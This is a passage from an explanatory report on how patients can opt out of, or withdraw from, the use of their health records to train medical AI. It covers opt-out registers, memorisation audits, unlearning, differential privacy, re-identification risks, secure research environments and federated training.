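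England offers all of these channels, but one family may have to use several of them to opt out. According to medConfidential, one paper form used to cover a whole family and both kinds of opt-out. Since 2018, a couple with children aged 15 and 8 have needed one paper form for the GP practice, three online requests and another form posted for the younger child. The group also complains that NHS England's GP registration process does not include a question about the Type 1 opt-out.

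Someone must then check that the request came from the patient, or a relative could change the patient's choice. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) does not require a signature, so a country can use its electronic identity card or the login for a patient portal. Misek and colleagues advise collecting only the details needed to find the right person. A password that lets a patient read test results should also be enough to refuse secondary use.

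### Twenty-six steps in Ohio

Alex Rosenblat, a researcher at the merged American newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup, registered as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals to see whether she could refuse data sharing. Her account of University Hospitals in Ohio, *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out of sharing* (The Markup, 2026), shows how a right to refuse can fail at almost every step.

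Rosenblat found three uses of her data in the hospital's terms. The hospital would share her records through two exchanges, Epic's Care Everywhere and CliniSync in Ohio. It would also own any photographs or recordings of her and could use them for any lawful purpose, which seems broad enough to include training AI. The hospital told her she could refuse all three.

She needed 26 steps, a notary and a flight to Las Vegas to find out how. Forms and websites lacked contact details, customer service did not respond, and employees gave her wrong information. In the end, the hospital would not follow its own policy, which appeared to let patients refuse photographs and recordings.

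The first two uses were mainly for patients' care, but a hospital could put the same obstacles in front of someone refusing research. Other providers avoid these obstacles. A leaflet from Orthopedic One, an Ohio practice, explains that patients can hand the CliniSync form to their provider, but must have it notarised or witnessed if they post it. Blanchard Valley Health System's *Update Your Health Information Exchange Consent Status*, also from Ohio, offers an online form instead. Duke Health's *Opt Out of Care Everywhere* directs patients to a setting in their portal, and RUSH, in Chicago, covers several exchanges with one form. These are the providers' own instructions, and nobody seems to have tested whether they work.

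In an earlier case, Rosenblat's gynaecologists used check-in software from Phreesia, which asked to use her health data for marketing. The form was labelled "Required", although by law it had to be optional. She refused, but Phreesia later told her that she had agreed and took 81 days to admit its mistake. She had kept her own records of each refusal, which few patients do. Phreesia changed the label months later, after she complained to the federal health department and a radio programme covered the story.

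In The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026), Rosenblat describes a clinic in Virginia whose online privacy notice presented "Say No Thanks" as a choice, though the only button was "I accept". She emailed the address in the notice and got a helpful reply the same day. The company managing the opt-outs then blocked sharing before her appointment. She asked the three companies involved in her check-ins who had designed the screen, and none gave a clear answer. A hospital that buys such software should therefore specify in the contract who must fix a form that does not let patients refuse.

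Stacey Tovino, a law professor whom The Markup paid for advice on HIPAA, suggests linking to the opt-out directly after the sentence that mentions it. Lior Strahilevitz, also a law professor, argues for "symmetry of choice", meaning that refusing should be as easy as agreeing. Either rule would have removed most of the work of opting out in Virginia.

Rosenblat was looking for problems, and her reports do not show how common they are. She notes in a companion guide for patients that some opt-outs were simple. But if a full-time researcher needed 26 steps, a sick patient with an appointment the next morning would probably give up.

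### Recording the refusal

With local lists, each hospital or practice records its own patients' refusals. Nobody has to build a national database, but a patient has to find every organisation that holds her records and refuse at each one. A central register lets her refuse once, and new hospitals can check it without contacting her. England uses both methods. A central register stores the National Data Opt-Out against the patient's NHS number, while local GP records hold the Type 1 opt-out.

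The EHDS does not require a central register of refusals. But one refusal must cover every data holder in the country, so a country with local lists needs a reliable way to pass refusals between them. Any register, central or local, must also handle cases where one patient has two identity numbers or two patients share one.

A refusal binds only projects approved after it takes effect. Suppose Clara posts a refusal form on 1 May 2029, the authority approves a company's permit on 10 May, and a clerk enters her refusal on 15 May. Misek and colleagues treat an opt-out as effective once the system has recorded it, so the company could use her scan until its permit ends. If she had refused online on 1 May, the company could not have used the scan. To avoid penalising people who use paper, countries could count a form from the day it arrives.

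Online requests can be slow too. UCLA Health (2024), in California, asks patients who opt out of its exchange through their account to allow up to five business days. The register also has to reproduce old lists of refusals, because an auditor checking a permit from 2029 needs to know whose refusal was in force on the day the authority approved it.

### What a register reveals

A register of refusals carries its own privacy risk, because a patient who wants fewer people to know about her must add her name to another list. A general refusal reveals little when one person in twenty has made one. Allowing more detailed choices makes the register more sensitive, because a refusal that covers only genetic data or psychiatric notes could suggest that the patient has something in them to hide.

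Misek and colleagues recommend storing as little as possible in the list of refusals, encrypting it and logging everyone who opens it. They would let a country ask why someone refused, but only after recording the refusal, so that nobody thinks a reason is required. They say officials should not use the list to contact people and try to change their minds unless a law expressly allows it, and companies that receive health data should never see the list.

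Replacing patient numbers with codes helps only if the method uses a secret key. An NHS number has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, so there are at most a billion valid numbers. Without a secret key, someone could compute the code for every valid number and see which codes are on the list.

A hospital can submit the identification numbers of the patients in a planned dataset and learn only which of them have refused, without needing a copy of the whole register. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines upholding objections under the national data opt-out* describes this kind of check, in which the agency uses a secure NHS England service to compare patients with the central list.

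### Removing the records

The hospital can remove the records of patients who refused before any data leave, or the access body can remove them when it assembles the dataset. Removing them at the hospital exposes less data. Misek and colleagues describe the access body's check as another line of defence. It can catch records that a hospital forgot to remove or missed because its list of refusals was old, but only if the access body can still tell whose records they are.

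The hospital therefore has to remove the records of patients who refused before it replaces names with codes and discards the key. Clerical errors can also prevent removal. If the clinic filed Clara's scan under a mistyped patient number, the software will not match it to her refusal. A project that combines data from five hospitals can include her data if just one of them fails to remove it.

### Confirmation and mistaken belief

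The register should confirm a refusal at once and let the patient check it later. Under the EHDS guideline, Clara could see her current choice and her past decisions, but not a list of the projects that excluded her data. She would therefore have no proof that anyone had acted on her refusal. Giving her that list would require someone to record every dataset that might have included her data, which would create another privacy risk.

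Confirming to patients that their opt-out has been recorded matters because many people in England appear to believe wrongly that they have opted out. MedConfidential compared polls, in which roughly 20% of people say they have opted out, with the share who have a National Data Opt-Out, which is about 5.4%. On these figures, at least 14.6% of people are mistaken, even if everyone who has opted out knows it.

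medConfidential acknowledges that the polls worded the question differently over the years. Some people may have been thinking of the Type 1 opt-out, which 3.3% have. If nobody with a Type 1 opt-out also had the national opt-out, 87 people in 1,000 would have opted out in some way, and at least 113 would still be wrong.

| Poll | Believe they have opted out | Official national rate used for comparison | Minimum mistaken per 1,000 |
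|---|---|---|---|
| Various polls, compiled by medConfidential | About 20% | About 5.4% | 146 |
| England, June 2025 | 12% "definitely" | About 5.4% | 66 |
| United Kingdom, May 2026 | 27% | 5.62% (England) | 214 |

The June 2025 poll comes from Understanding Patient Data, which also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of people did not know whether they had opted out. The size of the gap depends on the question, but all three comparisons show a gap. In one respect, these mistaken patients are worse off than people who have never heard of the opt-out, because they have no reason to look for it.

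#### Who says they have opted out

The latest figures are from Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of 1,279 adults. People who said they had opted out were more likely than respondents overall to use the NHS app (83% against 74%), to be confident that the NHS protects their data (64% against 52%) and to support using patient data to develop digital tools (42% against 35%). Younger people, Londoners and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they had opted out.

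Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out seems to reflect "informed caution" and a wish for control, rather than general opposition. This may be true of some people, but the published findings do not include respondents' own reasons. If the rest of the United Kingdom resembles England, at most about one in five of those who said they had opted out had actually done so. The survey's findings about this group therefore mainly describe people who wrongly believe they have opted out. For example, women reported fewer opt-outs than men, while the official figures show the opposite.

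Some people may opt out because of news coverage about Palantir, the American company that supplies software for the NHS's Federated Data Platform. Of the people who remembered such stories, 41% said the coverage made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it did not. But the National Data Opt-Out does not apply to that platform, so opting out would not have let anyone avoid it.

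### Checking whether an opt-out works

A low opt-out rate cannot show whether patients are content or have given up on the form. An authority can learn more from four checks:

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to refuse | Time volunteers from their first search for the form until they receive confirmation | Refusing takes much longer than agreeing |
| Share of refusals applied | Look in the dataset for people who refused before its approval | Any of them are there |
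| Error rate in released data | Divide the number of refusers' records released by the total released | The rate rises, or one hospital stands out |
| Differences in use | Compare completed refusals by age, language and disability | One group starts the process but rarely finishes |

The second and third checks can produce very different error rates for the same mistake. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, of whom 5,400 have refused, and its software removes the records of 98% of those who refused. It releases 94,708 records, including 108 that it should have removed. Only 0.11% of the released records are errors, but 2% of refusals have failed, so an authority should publish both figures.

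Checking a sample of refusals is also easier than searching the whole dataset. If an auditor randomly selects 300 refusers who would otherwise have been in the data and finds none of them there, she can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Someone independent of the hospital should choose the sample, and the hospital needs to keep the key linking records to patients until the audit is over.

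Differences between groups are harder to measure. NHS Digital's dashboard does not report opt-outs by language or disability, and recording those details would make the register more sensitive. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, 2024) linked practices' opt-out rates to the deprivation of their areas, but area averages cannot show whether a blind patient could use the form.

An authority can find out whether patients are able to refuse by asking volunteers to try it in a test version of the system. The volunteers could include patients who use screen readers, patients who need an interpreter and patients over 80. If half of these patients cannot finish, while most of the other volunteers finish in five minutes, the authority should fix the form before it treats these patients' silence as a choice.

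## Handling withdrawal after a model has been trained

Suppose Clara consented to the company using her head scan and later regrets it. The hospital can hold back a scan it has not sent, and the company can delete a file from its dataset. Training is harder to undo, because her scan and other patients' scans shaped the same millions of parameters. Once the company has sold the model, copies also run on other hospitals' computers.

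| When Clara acts | If the company relies on her consent | If the company has an EHDS permit | What is possible in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital supplies the scan | The hospital must not supply it | Her opt-out works only if the authority has not yet approved the permit | The hospital can easily leave the scan out |
| After supply, before training | The company must stop using the scan and normally delete it | The scan stays in the project | The company can delete it if someone kept the code that links it to her |
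| After training | The company must delete the scan, but the earlier training remains lawful | The scan and the model both stay | The company can retrain the model or leave her out of the next version |
| After sale or release | The company must also tell recipients of her data about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The model stays in use | The company can replace its customers' copies, but cannot recall a model that anyone could download |

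### Withdrawal, erasure and the EHDS opt-out

Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make a company's earlier use of the data unlawful, but the company must stop any further use that depends on the consent. Article 17 gives the patient a right to have their data erased if the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. A company that asked for consent cannot fairly switch to another ground once the patient withdraws it. The same applies when consent expires on a set date.

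Researchers can refuse to erase data if erasure would probably make their research impossible or seriously impair it. Erasing one scan among several thousand will rarely meet that test. Researchers have a stronger case for refusing when a study is finished but a regulator still has to check its results against the original data. The EDPB's draft guidelines on research also discuss when researchers may limit the rights to erasure and objection, according to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*.

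Under Article 71(3) of the EHDS regulation, opting out does not affect permits already granted, even if the data are delivered later. If a patient opts out three weeks after the authority approves a permit, and the hospital delivers the scans two months after that, hers will still be included.

Misek and colleagues explain that the contents of the secure processing environment stay the same after an opt-out, because removing records midway would make it impossible to check the researchers' analyses. This is a good reason to keep a scan that researchers have already analysed, but a poor reason to deliver one that is still at the hospital, because leaving that scan out would not affect any existing analysis.

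If the company needs a new permit to train a successor model, Clara's opt-out will keep her scan out of it. The opt-out should also continue after her death, though national law may provide otherwise. While the first permit is in force, she can still object under the GDPR, but a company that holds only coded scans may be unable to find hers.

American patients have fewer rights when they withdraw consent. A patient can revoke a HIPAA authorization in writing, but the hospital does not have to undo what it already did in reliance on the authorization. HIPAA also gives the patient no right to recall scans that the hospital has de-identified.

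### When a model is itself personal data

If the trained model contains Clara's personal data, her right to erasure may extend to the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it and her withdrawal does not affect it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and the company must supply the evidence.

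A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The test covers all means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. So a model may pass when only a hospital's staff can query it, but fail once anyone can download it. Some models fail by design, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice.

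The board lists evidence a regulator should look for, including the choice of training data, privacy-preserving training methods, and tests against known attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack. If the company's documents do not support its claim that the model is anonymous, the regulator can find the company in breach of its duty of accountability. The opinion does not cover the special rules on health data in Article 9, so a company that trains on medical records must satisfy those rules separately.

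Regulators applying the opinion must take the board's latest guidance on anonymisation into account. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, a dataset that is anonymous for most people but not all counts entirely as personal data unless the holder treats the two parts separately. On this reasoning, a model would be personal data if an attacker could identify even one patient. Data can also stop being anonymous as techniques for identifying people improve. A contract that forbids customers to identify anyone can support technical protection but does not count as a legal prohibition.

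### Do medical models reproduce patients' data?

A model has memorised a record if its output depends on whether that record was in the training data. Memorisation is hard to measure in medicine because a model may correctly predict a patient's diabetes from learned patterns about what usually follows high blood sugar.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small generative model (49.5 million parameters) on the records of 228,508 patients of a Boston hospital. They gave it part of a patient's history and asked it to reproduce the next 100 events. It did at most 0.7 percentage points better for patients in the training data than for others. In a second test, they gave it just enough history to single out one patient with depression. At the best stage of training, it generated the diagnosis in 16.4%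 of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others.

The researchers also trained a second model after attaching a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. Medical knowledge could not help the model guess these labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, which is a real but very small leak. A model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

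An earlier experiment shows that what a model reveals about a patient depends heavily on what an attacker already knows. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, another model trained on records from the Boston hospital. The test flagged a patient if the model generated a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of attempts. It flagged nobody when the model was given only age and sex. When the model was given the first 50 codes in a record, the test flagged 202 patients for mental illness. Of those flags, 72% were correct, but the test found only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis.

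Many of these correct answers may come from sound medical inference. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little more than falls and a short emergency visit. The second case gives stronger reason to suspect memorisation, but proving it would require comparing the model with one trained without that patient's records.

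#### The patients whom averages hide

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models on each of seven medical datasets, using a random half of the patients for each model. They then tested whether an attacker could tell if a given patient was in the training data. This attack, called membership inference, usually requires the attacker to already have the patient's record. On average it did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right.

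Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, the attack scored at least 0.95 out of 1 against about one patient in ten with the largest network reported, and against no patients with the smallest. Patients from under-represented groups were often at greater risk. In the emergency records, people insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, made up more than twice as large a share of the most exposed records as of the whole dataset.

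If the company trained only on brain tumour patients, learning that Clara's scan was in the dataset reveals her diagnosis, whereas learning that it was in a general hospital dataset reveals little. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) therefore argue in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* that developers should test leakage patient by patient. They found that the developers of four systems that generate artificial records had all reported membership tests, but measured such different things that the results were hard to compare.

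These experiments make it hard for a developer to claim that a model is anonymous for everyone just because its average result is good. They do not show that outsiders can routinely extract patients' files from a medical model. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) itself notes that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get sensitive information.

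#### When the patient comes back

Memorisation can also affect a patient's care. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions for returning patients from models trained with and without their old records. In random forests, a common type of model, training on the old records made a statistically significant difference to 2.25% of predictions on later emergency visits. For two other types of model, the figures were 0.12% and 0.04%. Most changes were small, but on some records in the study they exceeded 70 percentage points, and a few appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

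The models' predictions tended to lean towards a patient's earlier state of health, so they missed more new conditions in people whose old records they had been trained on. Clara might therefore have a medical reason to want her scan removed from the model. The hospital could instead have a radiologist read her scans without the model, but only if it still knows whose scans the company used.

### Removing one patient's influence

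**Retraining from scratch** on the remaining records is the only remedy certain to remove Clara's contribution. To do this, the developer must still have the training data and be able to find her record in them. The hospital should therefore keep the key and send the company the codes of patients who withdraw, without their names.

**Training on shards** reduces the retraining needed when a patient withdraws. The developer divides the patients into groups, called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. If one million patients are split into 20 shards, one patient's withdrawal means retraining only the model for that patient's shard of 50,000. But each model learns from fewer people. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about ten times in the whole dataset, so at least half the shards would contain no case.

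**Approximate unlearning** starts from the finished model and adjusts its parameters to weaken the effect of her scan. One method runs training in reverse on her record, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it, and then trains briefly on other records to repair the damage. This can take minutes instead of days, but there is usually no proof that it worked.

Training a model on new data does not reliably make it forget old data. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that up to 87% of the content that models had memorised while training on medical text survived later fine-tuning. Near-copies are another problem. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that an altered copy of a text can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact duplicate. The study covered general language models, but its finding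 may matter for health records because doctors often copy passages from one note to the next. A company that makes its model unlearn a patient's discharge letter but misses a referral that repeats it may achieve little.

#### How to test unlearning

The best test asks whether anyone could distinguish the unlearned model from one that never saw Clara's scan. The method in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* can be adapted for this. The developer trains many models with her scan, applies the unlearning method to each, and trains many others without it. It then compares how confident the two groups are about her scan:

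separability = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores (on a logit scale) in the unlearned models, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for the models that never saw the scan, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the result is 0.5. An attacker could still exploit a difference in spread, so the developer has to compare the standard deviations too. If those are also equal, the scores don't help an attacker. If the means are 3 and 1, and both standard deviations are 1, the result is 0.92 and unlearning has failed. A result far below 0.5 is also a failure, because a model that is unusually bad at Clara's scan also reveals that her scan was in the training data.

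This test requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid, so developers tend to use tests that need less computation, such as a single attack on all the withdrawn records. The attack's average success rate over 5,000 records can look like guessing even if it succeeds against 20 of them. A stronger attack may also succeed later where this one failed. The tester also needs a copy of each withdrawn record to check whether unlearning worked, which conflicts with the promise to delete it. A developer can reduce this conflict by testing first and deleting the records immediately afterwards.

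### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each patient's influence before anyone withdraws. During training, the developer caps how far any one record can move the parameters and adds random noise to each update. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's records, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

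A small ε means strong protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with Clara's records as without them. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 times, which by itself is a very weak guarantee.

Developers often apply the guarantee to each record, although a patient may have several. If Clara has four scans and ε is 1 for each, her own ε is about 4 and the limit rises to about 55 times. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues found that stronger protection made the attack less successful, but that some patients with several records remained more exposed than the record-level guarantee suggested. They recommend setting the guarantee for each patient.

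The noise reduces accuracy, especially for rare diseases. For example, a hospital publishing the number of patients with a disease at ε = 0.1 can add noise that shifts the figure by 10 on average. This hardly matters for 10,000 patients with diabetes, but it is half the total for a disease with 20. Training a model is more complicated, but learning from a few unusual patients while hiding each of them is difficult for the same reason. Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly, but they consider some trade-off inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Developers should therefore report accuracy for each disease, with and without the noise.

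If ε is small, withdrawal matters less, since the model would have been almost the same without Clara's data. But the guarantee covers one patient at a time and puts almost no limit on the combined effect of removing 5,000. It also will not satisfy a patient who withdrew because she does not want a company to profit from her scan.

### If 5,000 patients withdraw each year

Suppose a company trains a model on the records of one million patients and 0.5% of the original group withdraw each year. That is 5,000 people, or about 14 a day. Suppose also that a full training run takes one machine four days, the time that Stibbe and colleagues allowed for their small model.

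| Policy | Training each year | Withdrawn patients still in the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain at each request | 5,000 full runs, keeping 55 machines busy all year | About 55, who withdrew during the latest run |
| Retrain one of 20 shards at each request | The equivalent of 250 full runs, on about three machines | About 3 |
| Retrain once a year | One full run | 2,500 on average, and about 5,000 just before the new version |
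| Never retrain | None | 5,000 after one year and 50,000 after ten |

Computing is not always the obstacle to retraining a model after a patient withdraws. Knolle and colleagues estimate that their membership inference experiments would take about 900 hours on one graphics processor. They trained at least 1,400 models, so each took under 40 minutes on average. These were small networks working mostly on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, but many diagnostic models are not much bigger.

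The larger obstacle is checking each retrained model. A hospital should not use a new version of a tumour detector until someone has confirmed that it still finds tumours, and nobody can do that properly 14 times a day. The sharded system has the same problem, because retraining any shard changes the combined predictions.

Annual retraining is the best default. A company that already updates its model every year can leave out the 5,000 patients who withdrew at almost no extra cost, and losing 0.5% of the records will rarely affect accuracy. On average, a patient who withdraws waits six months for a model trained without her data. Sharding would not reduce the retraining, since each of the 20 shards would have lost about 250 patients by the end of the year and would need retraining too.

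Never retraining is defensible if the model has strong patient-level differential privacy and passes tests for individual patients, or if the company will soon retire it. It is much harder to defend for a large generative model trained on doctors' notes. If such a model reproduces a patient's notes, the company should take it out of use at once, without waiting for the annual run.

Retraining a model doesn't protect patients who have withdrawn if customers keep the old version. The sales contract should require customers to install the new version and delete the old one by a set date. A company that publishes its model for download can't enforce this, so it should test more strictly for leakage of patient data before release. A model trained in a secure processing environment also has to pass a check before it can be taken out.

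### What the consent form should promise

A hospital should promise only what its contract obliges the company to do. For a model with annual retraining, the form could say:

> You can withdraw at any time, and your care will not change. From the next working day we will send no more of your records to the company. It must delete its copies within 30 days, and it may not use them to train another model. We cannot remove what a model has already learned from your records. The company must replace that model every January with one trained without the records of people who withdrew before 1 December. Hospitals that bought the old model must stop using it by the end of March.

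The gap between December and January gives the company time to train and test the new version. If the company does not plan to retrain, the form should say that the model will keep using what it learned for as long as anyone runs it. If the company will publish the model, the form should say that nobody can recall the copies.

The form should also avoid calling the model anonymous unless the company has tested whether it reveals individual patients. The hospital can keep a promise such as "We have tested whether the model reveals who was in the training data, and will publish the results." Clara should hear all this before she agrees, because only refusing at that point is certain to keep her scan out of the first model.

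## Safeguards for data used without individual consent

Many routes to training data let companies use health records without asking patients, and some patients cannot be asked because they are unconscious or have died. Someone else must then protect them. Removing names and keeping the data in a secure system make it less likely that a stranger will learn private information about a patient. Committees and commercial terms address concerns about who uses the records, for what purpose, and who profits.

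### Removing identifiers

Removing names, addresses and patient numbers prevents casual recognition, so an engineer who opens a file to fix an error will not learn that her neighbour has HIV. But someone who already knows a few facts about a patient can search for a record that matches those facts. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes software for removing identifiers from doctors' notes, warns that age, date and location together can still single people out.

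Whether such a search succeeds depends on what the attacker knows and how detailed the data are. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought a file of Washington State's hospital stays for $50 and compared it with newspaper stories about people taken to hospital. She matched 35 of 81 people each to a single record. The file included full zip codes, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor method would have removed. Kwok and Lafky (2011) compared about 15,000 records that met Safe Harbor with commercial population data and correctly identified two people.

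| Data | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State hospital stays | News stories about 81 patients | 35 matched to one record (43%) |
| Records meeting Safe Harbor | Commercial data on the population | 2 of about 15,000 identified (0.013%) |
| Head MRI scans | Photographs of 84 volunteers | Right person ranked first in 83% of cases |
| Chest X-rays | Another X-ray of the same patient | 95.55% of pairs judged correctly |
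| UK Biobank hospital records | One volunteer's month and year of birth and details of an operation | Her diagnoses found |

These percentages are not comparable. Sweeney started with people she knew had been in hospital, while Kwok and Lafky started with every record in the file. In the MRI test, the software had to choose among only 84 faces. Packhäuser and colleagues' network only compared pairs of X-rays, which is easier than searching a large collection. If 4.45% of comparisons went wrong, an attacker who compared one X-ray with 200,000 others would get about 8,900 false matches. The attacker could shorten that list by keeping only the closest matches, or only patients of the right age and sex.

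*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 attacks, which on average identified about a quarter of the records. Most were small and used data that had not been de-identified to an accepted standard. The only attack on health data that met such a standard identified two people in 15,000. A 2015 correction disclosed that El Emam had founded a de-identification company, though this doesn't change the count. The review is too old to cover face recognition on scans or searches by language models.

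In March 2026 The Guardian reported that researchers had repeatedly posted UK Biobank data online by accident, including one file with diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a volunteer told a reporter only when she was born and what surgery she had had, and the reporter used this to find her hospital diagnoses. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will, and that an attacker would need matching information from another source.

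That is true, but relatives, colleagues and former partners often have this information, and they may be the people from whom a patient most wants to hide the rest. Rocher and Morley add in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that, under British law, the regulator treats data as personal if someone could identify people using public sources and standard investigative techniques, even if an organisation calls the data "de-identified".

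Identifying details are harder to remove from doctors' notes than from tables, and a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital should therefore test any tool on a sample of its own notes.

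A hospital can simulate an attempt to identify patients before it releases their data. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a method in which a language model extracts clues from a case summary and ranks possible patients. The audit then produces a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can edit or withhold the summary. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a re-identification risk threshold of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven. The audit can underestimate the risk from a real attacker who knows more than the simulated one.

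### Secure processing environments

Many secure processing environments in Britain follow the "Five Safes", a framework covering projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Before a researcher gets access, the operator checks her identity, approves her project and removes direct identifiers from the data. She then analyses the data on the operator's computers, which log her work and restrict copying. Before she can take out her results, staff check them in an "airlock", where they might remove a figure that describes only two patients.

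From 2024 most researchers using UK Biobank data had to work on its platform. The rules forbade them to download individual records, but the platform had no airlock, so nobody checked the files they took out. In April 2026 an anonymous emailer warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank's volunteers had consented to research, but data holders use the same kind of platform for the records of patients who were not asked.

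UK Biobank's June oversight report (2026) links three listings offering data for sale to approved projects involving Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. Checks on who could access the data failed in at least those two cases, and a check on what data left the system could have stopped all three.

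UK Biobank estimates that checking outputs manually would take more than 80 full-time staff, because so many researchers use the platform, and is buying an automated system. UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins set out a plan to reopen it in stages from September, at first without downloads. On 13 November, Cui reported in *Caixin* that an outside security firm had cleared the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. By then, researchers had been without access for more than six months.

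A secure environment cannot protect data that has already been downloaded. UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data under its earlier rules, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. The campaign group medConfidential says in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* that hundreds of other organisations receive the same kind of linked NHS hospital data, usually including data on people who have opted out. If so, patients who never volunteered their data face a similar risk.

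#### Checking a trained model

Staff who check exports can read a table of averages, but they cannot find patient records in a model by reading its parameters. A model with 50 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up about 200 megabytes, enough to store 400 characters about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants. A researcher could deliberately hide records in a file that looks like a model, or unintentionally export a model that has memorised some.

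*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that secure environments had no mature way of checking models for disclosure risks. It warns that a model can be unsafe even if a checker sees nothing wrong with it. UK Biobank's oversight committee thinks there is "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

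*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, a software package for assessing how much a model might disclose about its training data before it leaves a trusted research environment. Running realistic attacks on a model takes a lot of computing, so *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) proposes starting with checks that need less, based on the model's training settings and finished structure. These checks can catch risky models early, but passing them does not prove that a model is safe.

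medConfidential would keep large models inside the environment and release only the findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This suits research whose result fits in a paper. It doesn't suit the Dublin company, because its tumour detector is the result. The operator could instead run the detector on its own server and let hospitals send scans to it, so that nobody else holds the parameters. It would still have to test whether the answers reveal anything about the patients in the training data.

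### Federated training

Federated training leaves the records in each hospital and moves the model instead:

1. The company sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and computers.
3. Each hospital returns the changed parameters, but no scans.
4. The company averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and sends out the new version for another round.

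If hospital k has nₖ of the n scans and its training produces the parameter value wₖ, the new value is

w = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

Suppose three hospitals hold 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 scans, and they return values of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 for one parameter. The new value is the average weighted by each hospital's share of the scans, which is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.41.

Federated learning works across many hospitals. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model on scans of 6,314 people with an aggressive brain tumour at 71 sites. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. This comparison does not show how well a model trained on all the scans in one place would have done.

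Federated training prevents a company from building a central collection that someone could steal, sell or forget to delete, but data can still leak. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images from the updates that participants exchange during training. Hospitals can use encryption to combine their updates so that the company sees only the total, but the finished model may still have memorised some records.

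The method also does not settle whether the hospital needed permission. The GDPR covers every use of personal data, not only transfers, so a hospital that trains the company's model on its patients' scans needs a legal basis for doing so. Keeping the scans at the hospital may make that use easier to justify and may avoid some rules on disclosure or export, but Clara's scan still helps build the same commercial product. Each hospital must also remove the records of patients who refused, and the company cannot check this because it never sees the data.

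### Committees, data trusts and registers

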